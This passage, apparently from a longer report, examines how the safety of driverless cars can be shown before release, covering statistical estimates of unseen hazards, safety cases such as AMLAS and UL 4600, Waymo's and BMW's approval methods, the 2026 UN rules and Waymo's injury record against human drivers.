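Suppose a company logs 10,000 encounters on the road, sorts them by type, and finds 40 types that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The reason is that an encounter picked at random from the log can stand in for the next one. Its type would be new, compared with the other 9,999, only if it appears once in the log, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters.

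The 0.4% does not measure severity, since it covers a cow on a trailer as well as an overturned petrol tanker. The company can narrow the count to dangerous encounters, though this still does not distinguish a dented bumper from a death. If the safety driver had to intervene in two of the 40, the estimated chance of a new and dangerous type is 0.02%. If none of the 10,000 encounters was dangerous, the estimate is zero, but by the 3/*p* rule the true figure could still be as high as 0.03%.

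The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a type. If "animal on the road" is a single type, a kangaroo counts as familiar once the log contains deer, whereas almost every encounter is new if each combination of animal, weather and light is its own type. A type that appears only two or three times in the log isn't well understood either, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to types that appear too few times for a learned component to handle reliably.

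Engineers who check the estimate every week and stop testing when it looks low enough give themselves many chances to stop on a lucky week. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a limit that stays valid whenever testing stops. It works like a series of bets by a gambler who claims that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit *u*. In the simplest version, each trial without a new kind of failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + *u*, and each trial with one multiplies it by *u*. If the true chance were *u* or higher, the bets would be fair at best, and the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. Reaching that amount therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence.

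If no new kinds of failure appear and *u* is small, reaching 20 times the stake takes about 3/*u* trials, as in the 3/*p* rule. Showing that new hazards appear less than once per 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a new one.

Li and colleagues tested the full method on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote software, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than one in ten further sessions would produce a new kind of failure. That limit is far too high for a car, but software developers can run thousands of sessions cheaply.

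The method requires test inputs that match real use, or that differ from it in a known and limited way. If a company's log has too little night driving, the company can give those hours more weight, but weighting can't make up for situations the log doesn't contain, such as kangaroos on the road when all the driving was in Arizona. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

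### Koopman's heavy-tail objection

ISO 21448 works best when engineers can find most of the hazards. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two cases to show how badly this condition can fail. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. In one case the surprises come from 100 kinds of scenario, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In the other they come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

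Each car then drives a billion test miles, and its engineers fix everything they find. The car with 100 kinds of surprise encounters each kind about ten times, so with luck its engineers fix them all. The car with 100,000 kinds encounters only 1% of them. After a thousand fixes, it still encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is hardly better than before.

If one kind of scenario occurs once every *d* miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* miles is 1 − e^(−*n*/*d*). The table extends Koopman's example with this formula to a shorter test and fewer kinds of scenario.

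| Kinds of surprise (one per million miles in total) | Found in 100 million miles | Miles per surprise after fixes | Found in 1 billion miles | Miles per surprise after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly all | 22 billion | all | none left |
| 100 | 63% | 2.7 million | nearly all | 22 billion |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.001 million | 1% | 1.01 million |

Koopman believes that road hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that rare hazards are so numerous that together they still matter. If so, real cars would be closer to the bottom row.

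The engineers could at least use the Good-Turing estimate to find out which case they are in. After a billion miles, each car has logged about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none of the 1,000 is the only one of its kind. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 are, so the estimate is 0.99 new surprises per million miles, and the engineers know that their fixes have achieved very little. Testing can therefore show that the unknown area is too large, but showing that it is small enough is much harder, because that takes about as many miles as bounding the harm directly.

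Simulation can still miss rare hazards that are absent from the recorded driving it uses. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) consider a company that simulates 10 billion miles using 100 million miles of recorded driving. An event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in those recordings, and there may be thousands of such events. They conclude that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios before release may be unaffordable, and they would rely partly on feedback from cars in service.

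The objection is much weaker for driver assistance than for driverless cars, which have to handle everything themselves. In *Coverage Driven Metrics*, Koopman points out that a system that rescues a careless driver nine times out of ten is still a gain, as long as it does no harm the tenth time.

### Searching for rare scenarios

Supporters of the scenario approach reply that engineers don't have to wait for rare events. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* describes a tool that looks for what a set of failures has in common, retrieves similar recordings to test the idea, and selects new training examples if it finds a real weakness. The self-driving truck company Kodiak has a tool that searches for situations likely to end in a collision and uses the results in a model of overall risk. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves.

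This is a good reply if many rare scenarios share a cause. If Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise came from only 100 weaknesses, and engineers repaired those weaknesses instead of handling each scenario separately, a billion miles would again be enough. For example, a better way of measuring distance would deal with kangaroos, jumping deer and children on trampolines together. The dispute is largely about how often real hazards share a cause, and there is little public evidence either way.

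*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that the real difficulty is the rarity of dangerous moments, which makes it hard for a neural network to learn from them, and that the shape of the tail isn't essential. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that if one training example in a million is safety-critical, the variance of each training step is at least a million times larger than if the network learned only from the critical examples. Common methods of rebalancing training data can handle up to about a thousand ordinary examples for each critical one, but in driving there are often more than a million.

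Liu and Feng may be right about learning, but the shape of the tail matters for Koopman's objection. The two cars at first encounter surprises at the same low rate, but only one improves with testing.

Liu and Feng have made scenario generation much more efficient. They train simulated traffic to challenge the car under test and let the traffic learn only from critical moments, which greatly reduces the variance. But they also report that many existing generators can handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

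Generated scenarios must also occur at realistic rates if engineers want to estimate risk from them. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulators often fail to reproduce real collision rates, largely because they represent unusual driving poorly. It found that a formula with one or two parameters described such behaviour well for both human drivers and automated cars. This should help engineers simulate extreme versions of familiar behaviour, but it can't add hazards that are missing from the simulator, such as an animal nobody has included.

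Generating test cases is already useful for studying how known scenarios go wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added eight kinds of disturbance, including fog, darkness and camera noise, to each of 1,996 recorded driving clips. They compared the paths that a vision-language-action planner chose with and without the disturbance. The planner tolerated more noise at stop signals than in ordinary lane-keeping. But when a disturbance changed the planner's stated reasoning, 11.8% of runs at stop signals fell into the two most severe groups of path errors, compared with 2.9% in lane-keeping. They measured severity by how far the path moved, since the clips contained no crashes. Measuring only how easily the planner fails would therefore make stop signals look safer than lane-keeping.

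Finding a hazard doesn't guarantee a fix, although Koopman generously assumes in his arithmetic that it does. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole driving task at once, which makes it hard for engineers to work out which new data would correct a recurring error. He expects AI-generated training data to help but not to be enough.

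According to Koopman, the industry has in practice accepted that it can't find enough unknown hazardous scenarios in advance, and relies on remote assistants, people the car contacts when it is unsure what to do. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The company also needs enough assistants to respond when many cars ask for help at once. Waymo had logged 100 million driverless miles by July 2025. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled in traffic.

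## The view that a reasoned safety case is enough

People who rely on safety cases think a company can responsibly release a self-driving car even when its driving record is too short to bound the death rate and its list of hazards is known to be incomplete. They ask the company to write down why it believes the car is safe enough, attach evidence for each step of the argument, and let people who did not build the car look for mistakes. If the argument survives that review, a named person accepts the remaining risk and is accountable for it.

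Supporters of this view have a practical reason for settling for an argument. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo's safety staff, reports that nobody can yet add up the risks from every source of harm into a single figure. Failure-free driving alone cannot provide enough confidence either, and *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that civil aviation faced the same problem in the 1990s. Zhao and colleagues' assessor, who was 90% sure of the car before any road test, needed grounds for that belief, and a safety case is the obvious place to set them out.

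Companies also have a legal motive. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that courts will scrutinise a manufacturer's reasoning again if a crash leads to a liability case.

### From nuclear plants to cars

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a wider change in regulation. Regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting safety goals and leaving operators to show how they met them, on the theory that operators know their own plant best and that detailed rules fall behind when technology changes fast. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. The latest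 addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

The theory suits driverless cars, because a regulator could hardly write detailed rules for software that changes every week.

### A safety case for a campus shuttle

Suppose a university wants to run ten driverless shuttles on a fixed route across its campus, in daylight, at no more than 8 miles per hour. The main claim of the safety case is that a shuttle is acceptably unlikely to seriously injure a pedestrian under these conditions.

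Engineers often draw such an argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain, they break the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence. They also write down the assumptions and operating conditions on which each claim depends, and mark any claim that still lacks support. The shuttle's case might include these three:

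| Supporting claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle never exceeds 8 mph | Tests of a limiter in the motor controller | A mechanic could reset the limiter wrongly |
| It brakes for any solid object within 5 metres ahead, whether or not the learned detector recognises it | Review of a simple lidar monitor's code; track runs with dummies | Heavy rain; objects below the laser beam |
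| It stops within 4 metres | Brake tests with a full load, on wet and dry ground | Ice |

The argument connects these claims by arithmetic. At 8 mph the shuttle covers 1.8 metres during a half-second delay and another 2.1 metres while braking at 3 metres per second squared. It therefore stops in 3.9 metres, about a metre short of anyone the monitor detected at 5 metres. This part of the argument doesn't depend on how often the learned detector misses people.

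A reviewer can now challenge the case. She might ask about a student lying on the path, below the laser beam, and the engineers would have to add a lower sensor. She might also ask about someone who steps out from behind a van 2 metres ahead. The brakes would barely have started to slow the shuttle, so it would hit that person at about 7.6 mph. The engineers would then have to add a fourth claim, that collisions at this speed rarely cause serious injury, or move the route away from parked vans.

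The same design fails at 30 mph. With the same delay and braking, the car needs 37 metres to stop, and if it braked for every solid object within that distance, it could hardly move through a city. It needs a learned component to work out which objects matter, so the safety case depends on claims about how well that component works.

### Arguing about a learned component

For driverless vehicles, the best-known standard built around safety cases is UL 4600, from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes it as goal-based and technology-neutral. A company states its safety goals and argues from evidence that the vehicle meets them, but the standard does not prescribe a design or safety method. This freedom is useful because designs differ so much, but it leaves open what would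 count as good evidence for a neural network.

Researchers at the University of York have tried to fill that gap with AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a network that finds and reads road signs. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. It may also read a sign correctly but place it wrongly, so that the car stops on a motorway for a sign meant for vehicles leaving it. AMLAS has six stages:

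1. Engineers identify how the component could contribute to harm in this particular car and setting.
2. They turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the network. "Stop at stop signs" might become "detect a stop sign at least 40 metres away, including in rain and low sun".
3. They set requirements for the training and test data, which have to stand in for the missing specification.
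4. They justify their choice of model and how they trained it.
5. They test the network on inputs that it did not see in training.
6. They check that the requirements still hold once the network is in the car. For instance, the car stores detected objects in a database of limited size, so it could detect a sign correctly and then discard it.

If the fifth stage reveals failures in low sun, the engineers go back to revise the requirements and collect more pictures. Each stage comes with a template for the argument, which the engineers fill in. Templates spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

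The main benefit of AMLAS is that every dataset and test has a stated purpose. A reviewer can ask why the test data contain no signs covered in graffiti, and the engineers have to answer or admit a gap. But AMLAS does not make the data complete, and Paterson and colleagues designed it for networks trained in advance on labelled examples, not for large language models.

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, from the same university, places the component's case inside a larger one. Habli and colleagues use AMLAS for the argument about the particular model and combine it with one about the whole system, including backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight. A third argument covers ethical trade-offs, such as between safety and privacy, and a fourth covers the abilities and safeguards of any general-purpose model inside the system.

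A medical example shows why the parts of a safety case need to connect. A learned system that recommends treatment for sepsis might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Doctors have to identify that danger, and engineers then have to penalise the model for such recommendations in training. A safety case that covered only the model's accuracy could miss the problem.

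General-purpose models are also starting to appear in cars, so engineers have new claims to support in a safety case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) provides safety case templates for cars that take instructions from people. Engineers have to argue both that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones safely.

### How Waymo approves a release

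Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most companies, and its early decisions could not have rested on mileage. Webb and colleagues report that by September 2020 its cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those without a person able to take over. By the 3/*p* rule, 74,000 miles without a death would support a limit of one death per 25,000 miles, which is too loose to be useful. Yet Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix. Its staff reviewed the results of all their safety methods in a set order and then applied what the paper calls "careful safety and engineering judgment".

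Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023 in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues. The 2025 paper on approval guidelines adds twelve criteria for reviewing each release. Each review covers a particular combination of software, vehicle, service area and fleet size. The safety case instead sets out and tests the argument that a release will be free from unreasonable risk if staff apply Waymo's methods consistently.

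That is an argument from a process to its products, which Littlewood and Strigini found to be a weak source of confidence. Waymo doesn't rely on the process alone, since its staff also test every candidate. The criteria include:

- **Collision avoidance.** Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares the car with a reference driver, for example a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.
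- **Predicted collisions.** Staff estimate collision rates at each level of severity from real and simulated events and compare them with human rates. They also consider how sure they are of the difference, and whether the new version is worse than the last.
- **Impeded progress.** The car has to meet target rates for improper stops and for getting stranded, which matter more in a large fleet.
- **High severity.** Staff check how the car handles situations that could cause serious injury, and how often they are still discovering new ones, which is similar in purpose to the Good-Turing estimate.

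A poor result on any of these criteria could hold up a release, but not all of them block it automatically. If the car fails one of its many detailed requirements, for example, staff assess the danger and send anything above "Very Low" risk to a separate risk management process. Final authority in the 2020 account lies with a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. Two of those three teams build or sell the service, which gives the board the knowledge to decide but also gives some members a reason to want the release. A Steering Committee now works alongside the board, according to Waymo's summary of the criteria (2025).

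Outsiders cannot repeat the review because Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measurements to use and then on minimum levels. That order is sensible. Until that agreement exists, however, readers know what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a release.

Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD independently audited its safety case programme over several months, using documents and staff interviews, and found that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard. The audit examined how Waymo creates and manages its safety case. A sound procedure makes a sound conclusion more likely, but the audit did not establish that the cars' residual risk is low.

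Regulators provide another check. In August 2026, California's utilities commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, more than six months after the company submitted it (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The plan covered a larger service area and a new vehicle, which the state's motor vehicle department had also approved.

Other developers decide in a similar way. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found that developers combine requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, and have no universal threshold. Besides approving or refusing release, they can restrict where the car drives or ask for more testing.

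### The UN regulations of 2026

International law on driverless vehicles now centres on the safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 to adopt a framework of two similar texts under separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

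Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Regulation 26 has no direct force in the United States. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the country will almost certainly not copy it into national rules, though it may still influence what American regulators expect.

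Manufacturers will need a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. They have to present a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and road tests, and the authorities can demand further tests before approval. After release, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

These requirements do not include a crash rate. According to Sidley's analysis, the January draft demands, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's delegate said in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

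The standard that the system should drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver also sets no numerical threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers explain how they interpret the phrase, and no approach counts as better than another. One company might compare its car with a model of an attentive driver, while another might list the behaviour it expects of a good driver and test for that, so the same car could pass one company's test and fail the other's.

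Regulation 185 is firmer about the range of testing. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which a safety case is robust only if the tests provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". The manufacturer has to state how it measures coverage and its target, so it can't simply report its mileage. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further and concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but the paragraphs it quotes list real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence.

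Much will depend on the assessors, because one country's authority could accept an argument that another would reject. In October 2026 officials and industry experts began a series of workshops to compare how they apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists a Japanese proposal on end-to-end systems, in which one model does the whole driving task. Japan is concerned that assessors can't see how such a model reaches its decisions or easily trace the cause of an accident. A safety claim about such a car is also hard to break into smaller claims about components, because the car has no separate pedestrian detector or route planner.

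### Objections and replies

Critics of safety cases worry most about the people who write them. A team that has to show its car is safe will naturally collect the tests the car passed. The standard example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that those who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed serious design flaws that let leaking fuel reach a hot pipe.

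Habli and colleagues accept the warning. They reply that a safety case should be a continuing way of thinking about risk, and that it turns into bureaucracy when people treat it as only a document. They are probably right, but a way of thinking is hard to enforce. A company can do more by paying a separate team to try to refute the case and letting that team delay a release. Outside reviewers also help if they can see the evidence as well as the procedures.

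Nobody has shown how well safety cases work. Habli and colleagues concede that critics, including Nancy Leveson, have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that they are effective as a form of regulation. Industries adopted them because they seemed reasonable. Better evidence would be hard to get because companies in the same industry usually work under the same rules and serious accidents are rare.

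Another problem is that nobody knows how much confidence a finished argument deserves. Goal Structuring Notation shows how the claims fit together, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that the notation offers limited guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient. Suppose a safety case depends on four claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, she should be about 81% sure that all four are true. Her confidence could be as high as 95% if the claims can only be false together, or as low as 80% if no two can be false at once. With twenty such claims, it could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

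Differences of this size can change how much testing is needed. If the main claim were the design goal in Zhao and colleagues' example, a reviewer who was 95% sure of it would need no test miles, while one who was 80% sure would need about 144 million test miles without a death. The 95% assigned to each claim was itself a judgement.

Supporters can reply that a safety case is useful without a final percentage. The reviewer of the campus shuttle found the gap below the laser beam without calculating anything, and the engineers could fix it. This supports using safety cases to find weaknesses more than it supports using them to decide on release, because the person signing still has to know when the remaining doubts are small enough. The shuttle's low speed limits the harm a mistake can do. For a fleet of cars at 30 mph, two careful people could read the same case and disagree, with no agreed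 way to settle it.

No safety case can list hazards that nobody has imagined, and the reviewer may share the writers' blind spots. For example, if they all live in Arizona, they may not think to ask about kangaroos. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) follows ISO 21448 in requiring a separate argument that unknown scenarios will not push the risk above the acceptance criterion. Engineers can support that argument by showing that they find new scenarios less and less often, but when the risk is death, this again takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

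Engineers can also add protection that works against hazards they haven't identified. The shuttle's monitor would make it stop for a kangaroo that jumped onto the path, even though nobody had thought of one. Such protection is the best answer to the objection where it is available, mostly at low speeds and in simple settings. A faster car depends more on learned components to respond correctly to something new, and its makers also rely on monitoring cars in service. This monitoring can prevent a second accident of the same kind, but the first may already have hurt someone.

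## The view that a system should be released if it is safer than human drivers

When reviewers of a safety case disagree about how much risk is acceptable, comparing the system with human drivers offers a way to settle the question. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, puts American road deaths in 2024 at 39,345, or about 108 a day. If driverless cars would kill fewer people over the same miles, then keeping them off the road also leads to deaths, and whoever refuses to approve the release shares responsibility for them.

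Supporters of this view would release a self-driving car once it has a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes less harm than human drivers do. No one then has to decide in the abstract how many deaths are tolerable. But showing that the car's rate of harm is below the human rate still requires an upper bound on the car's rate.

### The German ethics commission

The best-known statement of the criterion comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under its second rule, a state may license an automated system only if the system is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under the third, residual risks that technology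 cannot remove are no reason to refuse a license if the balance of risks is fundamentally positive.

Some summaries overstate the commission's position. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, lists among its key findings that automated driving is "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents. The commission wrote in its sixth rule only that introducing such systems "may be" ethically mandated. It also thought that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify requiring people to use them. Its second rule places the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, so it did not treat the total number of deaths as the only consideration.

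### What delay costs

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many deaths waiting might cause. They ran a model of American road deaths through 500 possible futures, comparing early release with late release in each.

In one example, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. By 2035 they are about 90% safer, and after 40 years they drive 80% of all American miles. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In a second example, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every future the model covered, and over the short term in most of them.

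The main reason is that the early cars have twenty more years on the road. They also improve sooner, because Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn from the miles they drive. A company that could learn nearly as much from simulation and a small test fleet, however, would lose much less by waiting. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Its users supply those figures, along with the growth in travel and how easily owners can upgrade older cars.

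The model also takes for granted that the cars really are 10% safer on the day of release. By the formula in the earlier RAND mileage study, confirming a 10% improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles. A company that believed its car was 10% safer could easily be releasing one that was 10% more dangerous, and early release would then cost lives until the car improved. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached such a threshold. She also worried that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought that the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

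The harm from a delay depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo (2026) estimated in June that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent one crash with a serious or fatal injury every eight days. By that estimate, taking them off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes. Delaying the ten campus shuttles by a year would directly cause almost no harm. So the argument from delay is weakest at a company's first release, when there is also the least evidence, unless that small release speeds up a much larger one later, as RAND assumes in its model.

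In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) raise a different objection, that promoters' talk of lives saved has crowded out discussion of other ways to make roads safer. Waymo replies that society can pursue safer roads, lower speeds and driverless cars together, and that private investors pay for the cars. This reply addresses competition for money better than competition for attention. It also leaves a problem for estimates of the lives lost by delaying driverless cars, because the human death rate they have to beat could fall in the meantime.

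### How BMW estimated the balance before release

BMW had to judge the balance before customers had used its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver can look away from the road but must take over when prompted. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the method BMW used for development and approval, with example numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism.

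They compare the car with human drivers at three levels of harm: any injury, severe injury or worse, and death. At each level, the car has to satisfy

*k* · *λ*(car) < *λ*(human),

where *λ* is the number of injuries per hour of driving and *k* is a safety factor greater than one. If *k* is 2, the car must injure people less than half as often as human drivers do. Only crashes that the car brings about itself count. The engineers leave out crashes that other people's misconduct causes and that the car could not have prevented.

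In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, of which 10 are fatal. Showing through test driving alone that the car kills less often would take 300 million hours without a death, by the 3/*p* rule. The engineers therefore estimate the risk one hazardous scenario at a time, and add up the results. For a brief event such as another car cutting in, the injury rate is

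how often the event occurs × the chance that the car reacts wrongly × the chance of a collision × the chance of an injury.

One event is a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead. Records show one fallen tree on German motorways in ten years, and the engineers assume one every five years to be cautious. Even if the car never reacted, this would add only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, or 0.4% of the human rate, so they accept the risk.

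A vehicle stopped partly in the car's lane is far more dangerous. Fleet data suggest that the car meets one every 50 hours. If the car never reacted, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal, causing two million deaths per billion hours. If the engineers allow this scenario one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react only once in two million encounters. Nobody could demonstrate so low a failure rate by staging the situation on a test track.

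BMW addresses this by using camera, radar and lidar channels and having the car brake when any two of them agree. In a simplified example, engineers record a thousand encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, respectively. A Bayesian estimate puts their miss rates at about 1, 2 and 3 in a thousand. If the misses are independent, two or more sensors will miss the same pedestrian about 11 times in a million. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole system would have taken about 100,000 encounters.

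This hundredfold reduction comes from assuming that failures are independent, which Butler and Finelli found impossible to test at such low rates. If some condition blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be ten times higher, and a thousand encounters would probably not include a case. BMW reduces the danger by training the channels on separate data, and the system in the example hands control back in rain. Werling and colleagues also analyze dependence between failures as a separate step, but engineers can model only the shared causes they have thought of.

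The inputs come from very different places:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How often each scenario occurs | Mainly customer fleet data |
| How often the sensors fail | Field data and designed experiments |
| The chance of a collision | Formulas and simulation |
| The chance of an injury | Accident statistics and crash simulations |
| Which scenarios to include | Systematic search, field data and expert judgement |
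| Which uncertainties to model | Expert judgement |
| How much risk to allow each scenario | The engineers' choice, revised as results come in |
| Software bugs | No estimate; engineers rely on a strict development process |

Engineers then simulate the scenarios many times with these inputs and check which inputs affect the total most. This is much better than a single guess about the whole car, because a critic can dispute a particular number. But the total covers only the scenarios on the list, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list. The total also omits software bugs, because there is no widely accepted statistical measure of software reliability. The estimated balance could therefore be positive when the real one is negative.

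BMW also made the problem easier by limiting the system to traffic jams. In another example, the engineers drop automatic lane changes because the sensors seem unlikely to meet the required failure rate. Narrowing the conditions like this can cut the risk a lot, but it may also make the criterion stricter, since human drivers may crash less in the easier conditions too.

### Waymo's record on injuries

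Waymo has enough driverless miles to compare injuries directly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. Scanlon and colleagues report that this adjustment raised the benchmark to more than 30% above the county average when the service expanded to all of San Francisco.

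Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that collides with somebody after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but dividing crashes by miles would make it look twice as bad.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
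|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method that it uses. Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 95% below the benchmark, and about 85% below it even at the top of the interval, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

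The gap varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, covered the first 56.7 million miles, to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% interval: 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. In the longer record to June 2026, the reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, against 169 expected.

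The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Crash records for driverless cars often include scrapes that nobody would report to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, it had only 35% fewer reportable crashes, and in Austin, where it had driven few miles, it had 4% more. Sorting the reports took judgement, but the injury result is close to Waymo's own.

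### What the record shows about deaths

At NHTSA's estimated 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary American driving would lead to about three deaths over 271 million miles. With no fatal crash, Waymo would almost have reached the required distance of 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. A single fatal crash raises that distance to about 435 million miles.

Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, an article by a Texas injury lawyer, counts three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car up to August 2026:

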